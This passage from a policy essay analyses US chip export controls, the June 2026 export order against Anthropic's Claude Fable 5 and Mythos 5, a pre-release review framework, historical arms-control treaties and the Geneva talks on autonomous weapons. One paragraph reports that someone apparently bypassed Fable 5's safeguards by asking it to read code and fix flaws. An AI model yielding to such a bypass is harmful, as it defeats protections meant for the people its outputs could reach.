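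BIS can fine a violator up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Such a fine matters a lot to an exporter or a foreign data centre that wants more chips, but BIS has little power over a developer in Beijing. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

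### Why the rule is unequal

The licence requirement depends on who the customer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the requirement has covered subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those subsidiaries operate. A Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needs a licence to buy H200s for weather forecasting, while an American company can buy any number of them and train a model, however dangerous, without asking BIS.

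Chip controls limit who can build a capable model, but they don't regulate how carefully anyone builds it. They can therefore complement a safety standard for American developers but can't replace one.

In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence when a qualifying American company building one there does not. BIS can punish the American company more easily, which is a reason to trust it with the chips. But the Malaysian company can't qualify for the exclusion, however carefully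 it screens its customers.

### The new rule on renting chips

A Chinese developer that can't buy chips can rent them in another country's data centre and send its work over the internet. BIS (2026) describes the rule that took effect on 19 November as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. That many chips can do a lot for an ordinary business, but a frontier developer trains on many thousands. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting out 700 chips at each of ten connected sites. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres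 that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This would set Moonshot back less than it sounds. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the best American one at release, and American progress is steady. With releases every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow from six months to twelve before the next release, averaging nine. With yearly releases, it would grow from six months to eighteen, averaging twelve. The lag would be longer if having less computing power also made each model worse.

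The law on rented chips was unclear before November, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking the rules in Thailand four months before BIS wrote an explicit rule on remote access. The older rule probably applied if Moonshot bought servers through a subsidiary, but if it only rented them, it may not have broken any rule in force at the time.

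Congress may tighten export controls further. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, which would extend the controls to rented chips. Supporters of tighter controls want to add three other bills to the annual defence bill. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking machines. Location checks seem the most useful of these measures because they would help BIS enforce existing limits.

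### Whether a lead makes AI safer

The safety argument for chip controls is that authoritarian governments would misuse powerful AI, that the controls keep those governments behind, and that democracies can use the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully. Each of these claims could be true while another is false.

The claim about misuse is plausible. In the June essay accompanying Anthropic's legislative proposal, Amodei describes automated surveillance of whole populations and armies of drones that would never refuse an unlawful order. He fears AI could make repression permanent. But he also thinks democracies need new protections against the same abuses, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. His company has already encountered this danger. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled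 Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Courts and elections make permanent repression less likely in the United States than in China, so an American lead is still preferable to a Chinese one. But chip controls do nothing to prevent abuse in the United States, and they probably do little to prevent forms of surveillance that already work with older chips and models.

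The evidence that the controls preserve the lead is mixed. Amodei credits them with a major part of it. But *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with comparatively little computing power. If Moonshot used banned chips, K3 shows that companies can get around the controls, and stricter enforcement might help. If it didn't, K3 suggests that a good team can nearly catch up without banned chips. The best evidence that access to chips still matters is that Moonshot itself expects its releases to slow.

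The lead is also short. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In 2026, CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models it tested were six to eight months behind. That lead may grow if AI speeds up AI research, but it is not yet the kind of advantage Amodei describes.

The United States has used little of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He defends the earlier pace by arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so extra time would have helped little. That may be right about 2023, but it is a poor defence of the pace in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The delays Anthropic has adopted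 since September are much shorter than the US lead.

This is to be expected given the race described earlier. American developers share the lead over China, but OpenAI and Anthropic each worry about losing to the other. If Alder and Birch are both American, a control on a Chinese developer doesn't change either one's reason to race the other. Chip controls can give American developers room to be cautious, but the developers will use it only if a law or an agreement also binds them.

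That room is limited. The 126-day delay estimated for a 60-day waiting period is about half of an eight-month lead or two-thirds of a six-month one. The United States could probably accept that delay even if China didn't slow down. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than either lead. Although Chinese developers might slow down somewhat anyway, because they learn partly from American models, a delay of that length would almost certainly require China's agreement.

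### What Anthropic, Nvidia and China want

Anthropic has asked for stricter chip controls for years. In March 2025 it made them one of its main requests to the White House (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the new policy of selling chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Digital Watch, *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*). In November he endorsed the three chip bills, according to Mowshowitz.

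The controls help Anthropic commercially by holding back developers that sell similar models for much less and by leaving more chips for American buyers, of which Anthropic is one of the largest. Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting the controls, although neither benefit shows that Amodei's fears are insincere.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells the chips. It recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion in early 2025 when the US government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, arguing that they push Chinese customers towards local chipmakers such as Huawei. Huang thinks the United States gains more if the world's developers build on American hardware. Amodei rejects this approach, saying that it treats AI as a matter of trade policy when AI is closer to nuclear weapons.

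Anthropic and Huang disagree partly because they are considering different timescales. Moonshot expects that it would take twice as long between models without its overseas computing, which suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet replace Nvidia's. That supports Anthropic's position in the short run. Over five or ten years, Huang could still be right that the controls gave China the incentive to build its own chip industry. In 2025 the Chinese government told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, so it seems willing to accept a disadvantage now in order to become independent.

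Nvidia's position on smuggling has held up less well. In May 2025 it dismissed Anthropic's claims about smuggled chips as "tall tales". If Kratsios is right about Moonshot's servers, at least some Chinese developers did get chips they weren't supposed to have.

China objects that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese development. US rules do treat a Chinese company with no military customers much like one that works for the army, unless it can get a licence. But China has built similar controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. It said it would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

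American officials denounced the Chinese rules as an attempt to control the world's supply chains, and China suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. The American rule on rented chips also covers foreign-made goods, and according to Morrison Foerster it sets no minimum share of American content. Neither government would accept from the other the kind of rule it imposes itself. Their complaints are good evidence that the rules are unequal, but they don't show whether the United States is right to think that Chinese control of powerful AI would be more dangerous than American control.

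### Seeking an agreement while keeping the controls

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Developers would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants to do this without giving up America's lead. His June essay calls for broader and tighter chip controls, shared with allies.

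The controls could help bring China to an agreement, because the United States could offer to lift them. But if China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted. It also has less reason to accept a common slowdown, which would keep it in second place. Alder and Birch start level in the payoff table, but a country that is behind may prefer to race if it thinks it can catch up.

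Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to everyone else. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually will. However, members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and China's present government is unlikely to give up its surveillance and censorship systems for access to Nvidia's chips. The offer is therefore attractive to countries like Brazil but gives China very little reason to join.

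The two aims conflict less if the US separates safety from political reform. It could offer to relax some chip limits on China in return for safety tests and inspections, while keeping the limits on China's army and police. The US would lose part of its lead, which Amodei wants to keep, but the lead would matter less if inspectors could confirm that neither side was racing. If China refused that offer, the case for keeping the controls would be stronger.

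Disputes arising from enforcement can also hinder agreement between the two countries. Yu reported that the accusations against Moonshot put their cooperation on AI at risk. The governments still kept talking that autumn, so the controls have not made talks impossible. It is unknown how much the controls have reduced China's willingness to reach agreements.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected users. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay asking for a legal power to block dangerous models to 11 June, the day before the government blocked Anthropic's models.

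According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

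The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a bypass. If so, enforcement was unequal, because the government restricted one developer's model for an ability it tolerated in another's.

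A senior government official gave a different account in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to deal with the problem. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government gave its evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

A ban on foreigners was an odd response to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same trick and a British hospital could have used Fable to protect its computers. The government singled out foreigners because it was using export law, which depends on nationality. The text of the rule treated foreigners unequally, but an American company bore the heaviest burden.

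On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)), a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove reports that Anthropic promised to give the government future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*).

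Anthropic's objections were consistent with its public position. It had asked for a law that allowed models to be blocked but set clear tests and protected against favouritism, and this order did neither. It also argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new models, which is a fair use of the role-reversal test. But Anthropic has been readier to trust the government's discretion over chips, where officials can also refuse a Chinese company a licence. The chip rules do at least have published thresholds, which the order to Anthropic lacked.

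The government had once planned a published threshold for models too. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026. This ended a general rule that any developer could read, but the government had already shown that it could restrict a single company's models by letter.

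### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The order to Anthropic came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The executive order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The executive order stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence.

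Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default (Stratfor). It released the model generally only after the administration approved it in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

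A developer may agree to a voluntary review because it fears an export ban if it refuses. Such a review can in effect bind one developer but not another if their risks of a ban differ. Suppose that a review would cost Alder and Birch $20 million each in delayed sales, and that a ban would cost either of them $500 million. If Alder faces a one in ten chance of a ban for refusing, refusal would cost it $50 million on average, so it agrees to the review. If Birch has friends in the White House and faces only a one in a hundred chance, refusal would cost it $5 million on average, so it can decline.

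Developers may also join out of self-interest. Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary rules for this reason. For example, early access for chosen partners could help a developer win large customers.

The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The table compares the framework with the order to Anthropic and the November chip rule.

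| | Chip rule, November 2026 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Pre-release framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 12 million TPP | None published | Classified |
| **Time to adjust** | 90 days for existing services | None | Up to 30 days of government access |
| **Public comment** | 60 days, after the rule took effect | None | None known |
| **Main legal duty** | To obtain a licence | To suspend foreigners' access | None |

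The chip rule is the most openly unequal of the three, but companies can tell from its text whether it applies to them. Only the government and the companies involved know what the framework requires, so nobody else can apply the role-reversal test to it. If the government held back one company's model and approved its rival's, the public could not tell from the result whether the reason was a real difference in danger or a political favour.

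Some evidence points to favouritism. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. But the government restricted OpenAI as well, and Conner grants that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. A simpler explanation is that the government was unprepared. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, said that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was left with an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals (PYMNTS).

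The framework can also fail in the opposite direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. A company the government favours could then release a dangerous model that nobody had examined properly.

Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, provided that the government discloses them, courts can review them and perhaps Congress can overrule them. This is close to what Anthropic asked for. Under such a law, the government could keep sensitive test questions secret and still publish the level of danger at which a restriction applies. Anthropic could then have tested Fable 5 against that level before releasing it, and OpenAI would have faced the same limit with GPT-5.6.

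## Treaties that set different duties for different states

A government can impose an unequal rule on a company under its jurisdiction, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. But a treaty binds a state only if it agrees, so a treaty that favours the stronger side has to offer the weaker side something in return. Japan accepted such a bargain over battleships in 1922, the Soviet Union refused one over atomic energy in 1946, and most of the world has accepted one over nuclear weapons since 1968.

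### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan*, the American financier Bernard Baruch (1946) proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work worldwide, from uranium mining onwards.

The Australian minister Evatt passed Baruch's exact terms on to his government in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The manufacture of bombs would stop, and the United States would dispose of those it had, only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up severe punishments for violations.

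Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which controls would follow a ban. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the proposal as an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks.

Each side had a good objection to the order of steps the other proposed. If the United States had scrapped its bombs first, a hidden Soviet programme could have produced the only bombs in the world. If the Soviet Union had accepted controls first, it would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners and given up its own programme while the Americans were still armed. It also had little assurance that the Americans would then disarm, because Baruch made the American contribution depend on the controls being "adequate" and on US constitutional processes. The United States could therefore have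 backed out after the inspectors had gone in.

Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would have lost its veto too, but the burden would have fallen more heavily on the Soviet Union, which had hardly any allies on the commission and could expect to be outvoted. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a newspaper report of the vote on 30 December, in which ten members backed the plan and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

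The Soviet Union could also expect to catch up. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American science administrators Bush and Conant thought during the war that their country's lead would last three or four years at most. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, just over four years after the first American one. A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan, which never took effect. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

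### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set unequal limits on each state's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. Article IV allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons (60 per cent as much), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (FCDO 1924). But Article V set the same limit for all five states on the size of any single capital ship, 35,000 tons.

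Japan accepted because a building race would probably have left it worse off. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan's capital ship fleet was 55 per cent the size of the American one when the talks began, but its national income was only 18 per cent of America's. The treaty therefore gave Japan a slightly higher ratio than it already had, and a far higher one than it could have kept in such a race. If the fleets had ended up in proportion to the two economies, Japan would have had about 95,000 tons to the Americans' 525,000.

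The treaty also restricted the stronger side. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. Under Article XIX, the United States could not build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, so its ships would have had to fight a long way from a strong base. Japan also won a smaller concession. According to Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship, and scrapped more old ships, while the Americans finished two battleships that were nearly complete and the British could build two more.

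Some Japanese officers drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial power. The president of the Naval Staff College, who was also at the talks, thought war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. This view spread. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, the others refused, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended in December 1936, after nearly 15 years.

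The 1922 limits had worked fairly well for the ships they covered. In 1930 the parties even agreed not to start any replacement capital ships before 1937, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. But the competition moved to other ships. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the limits, and Japan designed one, the *Ryūjō*, to take advantage of this. A developer that keeps its model just below a compute threshold does much the same.

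A successor treaty of 1936 (text in the National Library of New Zealand) limited the guns of capital ships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose. The condition let the other powers try for a stricter rule without being bound by it if their main rival stayed out.

### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

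The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and must accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work (Article III). In return, they keep the right to nuclear power (Article IV), and every member promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament (Article VI). The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and does not require the five to accept inspections.

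The cut-off date fails the role-reversal test, because exploding a bomb before that date does not make a state more responsible. India called the treaty discriminatory for roughly this reason and refused to join. It tested its first device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Most other states joined the treaty because they gained more from their neighbours' restraint than they lost by their own. Sweden, for example, had studied building a bomb, but it was safer without one if nearby countries also went without. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many poorer countries had no realistic chance of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining.

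The treaty has done well at its main aim, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, for more than half a century. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty has been much less successful in getting the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their promise to disarm. All five still have nuclear weapons, and although the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, this was mostly through separate deals between Washington and Moscow.

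In 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to enforce the nuclear-armed states' promise to pursue disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and members could have extended it for short periods only, depending on progress, but they made it permanent. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty that lets the leading states keep dangerous systems in return for a later concession could also fail to secure that concession, unless the other states' duties expire when it isn't made.

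### When a limit freezes a lead

Limits on AI could have similar effects, but much depends on how states design them. "A cap on capability" could mean that each state stops at its current level or that all states share one ceiling. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, the upper end of CAISI's estimates in 2026. If both sides stop where they are, the United States stays eight months of progress ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If the agreement instead sets one ceiling at the current American level, China can keep going and reaches it after about eight months.

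Limits on computing power differ in the same way. A quota for each country's total stock of chips, based on what it has now, would resemble Article IV of the naval treaty and write the American advantage into the agreement. An equal limit on each training run would resemble Article V. But a country with more chips could still run more experiments, and one with better methods would get a more capable model from the same computation.

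The same limit on capability for every country would still give the one with more chips an advantage if the agreement collapsed. Suppose training the next generation of models takes 60 units of computing power for one month, and the United States has 30 units and China 6. The United States could train its new model in two months, while China would need ten. China might therefore want limits on chips as well as models, while the United States might want to keep its spare chips as insurance against cheating.

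A follower could still prefer to freeze the race, even in second place. Suppose it values winning at 10, losing at 2 and a frozen second place at 4. If its chance of winning is *p*, then racing is worth:

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

This is less than 4 when *p* is below 25 per cent, so a follower with a poor chance of winning prefers the freeze. The leader also values winning at 10 and losing at 2, and values a frozen lead at 8. Racing is worth 10 − 8*p* to it, so the leader prefers the freeze only when *p* is above 25 per cent. If the two agree about the odds, they can't both prefer the freeze, because whatever one gains the other loses.

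A shared danger can make both states prefer the freeze. Suppose racing also has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. The value of racing falls to 0.8 × (2 + 8*p*) for the follower, which now prefers the freeze when *p*, its chance of winning, is below 37.5 per cent. For the leader, the value falls to 0.8 × (10 − 8*p*), which is less than the 8 it gets from the freeze whenever *p* is above zero. Both therefore prefer the freeze when *p* is between zero and 37.5 per cent.

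The figures are invented, but the reasoning fits the history reasonably well. Japan had little chance of outbuilding the United States in 1922, and a naval race would have been very expensive for both. The Soviet Union in 1946 was likely to get the bomb within a few years, so it had much less to gain from a freeze. China's position in AI looks closer to the Soviet one, since China is only months behind and may expect to catch up.

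That could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap starts to grow, or if Chinese leaders come to believe that the race itself could end in disaster. The United States could also make second place more attractive, as it did for Japan by leaving Guam unfortified. It could, for example, relax some of its chip controls.

### How governments exempt themselves from AI rules

States have also written AI rules that bind companies but leave out much of what governments do. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that anyone sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. A system that its maker also sells for civilian purposes is still covered, so military use doesn't exempt the largest general-purpose models.

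The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which countries outside Europe can also join, does not cover national defence. A state also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. For private companies, a state can choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures", so the convention's civilian rules can also differ between members.

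These exclusions treat all members alike but treat governments differently from everyone else, and they probably cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The EU's Act, for example, imposes duties on a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, but not on an air force that uses it to decide whom to bomb.

The EU's justification is that national security is the responsibility of its member states, and that international law is a better framework for AI used in war. This is reasonable in principle, because a regulator of consumer products knows little about combat. But this approach works only if international law contains suitable rules, and states have been arguing about such rules in Geneva for more than a decade.

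### The United States and Russia on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person stepping in. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States opposed a formal treaty partly because it feared the treaty would hobble useful military technology in the countries that actually complied. In effect, it was refusing to follow a standard alone when it doubted that others would keep it. It instead offered non-binding principles based on the Pentagon's own policies. The fear of cheating is serious, since software that lets a drone choose its own target is easy to hide, but it is a better argument for adding checks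 to a treaty than for rejecting one.

Later votes are harder to explain this way. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a November 2025 resolution that mainly called for more international discussion of military AI. A UN committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. A discussion imposes no rules, so it cannot disadvantage a country that obeys them. The American delegation objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

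It also voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, which called for humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, so many states besides the United States and Russia had doubts about it.

In September 2026 experts from the member states finished a draft text on autonomous weapons. Xinhua, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day. One would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another would have required a person to review an AI system's chosen targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes, so they were less able to defend the wording even though they may have had an equal vote.

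The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to those the Americans helped delete. The United States was therefore keeping its safeguards in a document it could change alone, much as a developer does with a safety framework, rather than asking other countries to be more careful than itself. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published a new version.

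According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine chooses the target, but they don't settle how much a commander has to understand about a weapon before releasing it, which is what many other states want to regulate.

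### China's distinction between use and development

China's position has moved back and forth. Lawfare reports that China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the blinding lasers protocol, in a December 2016 paper but left this out of an April 2018 paper. A few days after the second paper, China's delegation called for a new protocol but stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) still counted China among 26 states that supported a ban.

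China was not breaking its own proposed rule, which would have allowed it to develop and build these weapons. The same convention's protocol on blinding lasers set a precedent by banning their use and transfer but not their development. No army has used such lasers much, so a ban on use can succeed, particularly when the weapon is not very valuable.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but allowed countries to keep making it. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. But Italy, which had accepted the protocol, used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had none. A ban limited to use seems to have protected countries best when they could retaliate. A ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, would therefore favour states that can afford to develop them, such as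 China and the United States, even though its text would be the same for all.

China's definition would narrow the ban further. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China proposed five essential features in 2018. To meet the definition, a weapon must be lethal, act without any human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and be able to learn and expand its own abilities. A drone with an off switch would fall outside this definition. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

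Since then China has continued to support the talks while committing to little. China (2022) called for a balance between "legitimate defense development" and humanitarian concerns, and China (2025) described the convention's role as irreplaceable. Because the convention works by consensus, China can support a strong treaty there knowing that Russia or the United States will probably block it.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

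The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Three weeks earlier, a UN committee had voted 163 to 5 to urge them to do so. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the main proposals and the result were as follows.

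| | What states would produce | Timetable | Days of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **Austria and six other states** | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| **Proposal in the conference papers** | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Final decision** | An "instrument", with its legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

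The United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about revision has some force because the technology changes quickly. The argument about avoiding delay is weaker, since the United States wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version.

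Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The experts' 2028 report will recommend whether to make the result binding, but the experts must also agree by consensus.

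Accounts differ on who is to blame for the weak text. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from large arms producers such as these two. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia had stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a compromise. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany helped to write the EU's law, which leaves military AI to international law, so their reluctance to accept a binding agreement weakens the case for leaving it out. China said it supported, or would at least accept, a new protocol.

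A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. They may have feared that a treaty would make these weapons harder to defend in public or to sell, even for countries that never signed it. Supporters of a ban can still negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster bombs. Campaigners count 98 states that support or are open to binding rules, according to Jurist.

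The Japanese report makes the best case for staying with consensus. If Russia, China and North Korea remained outside a treaty, Japan would give up weapons that its neighbours kept. That would be a problem for an exposed country, but a smaller one if the treaty banned only weapons that nobody can predict or control, since Japan would gain little by having those.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

At a White House summit in September, China's President Xi urged that AI stay under human control while US President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

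Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November but remained far apart on wider rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

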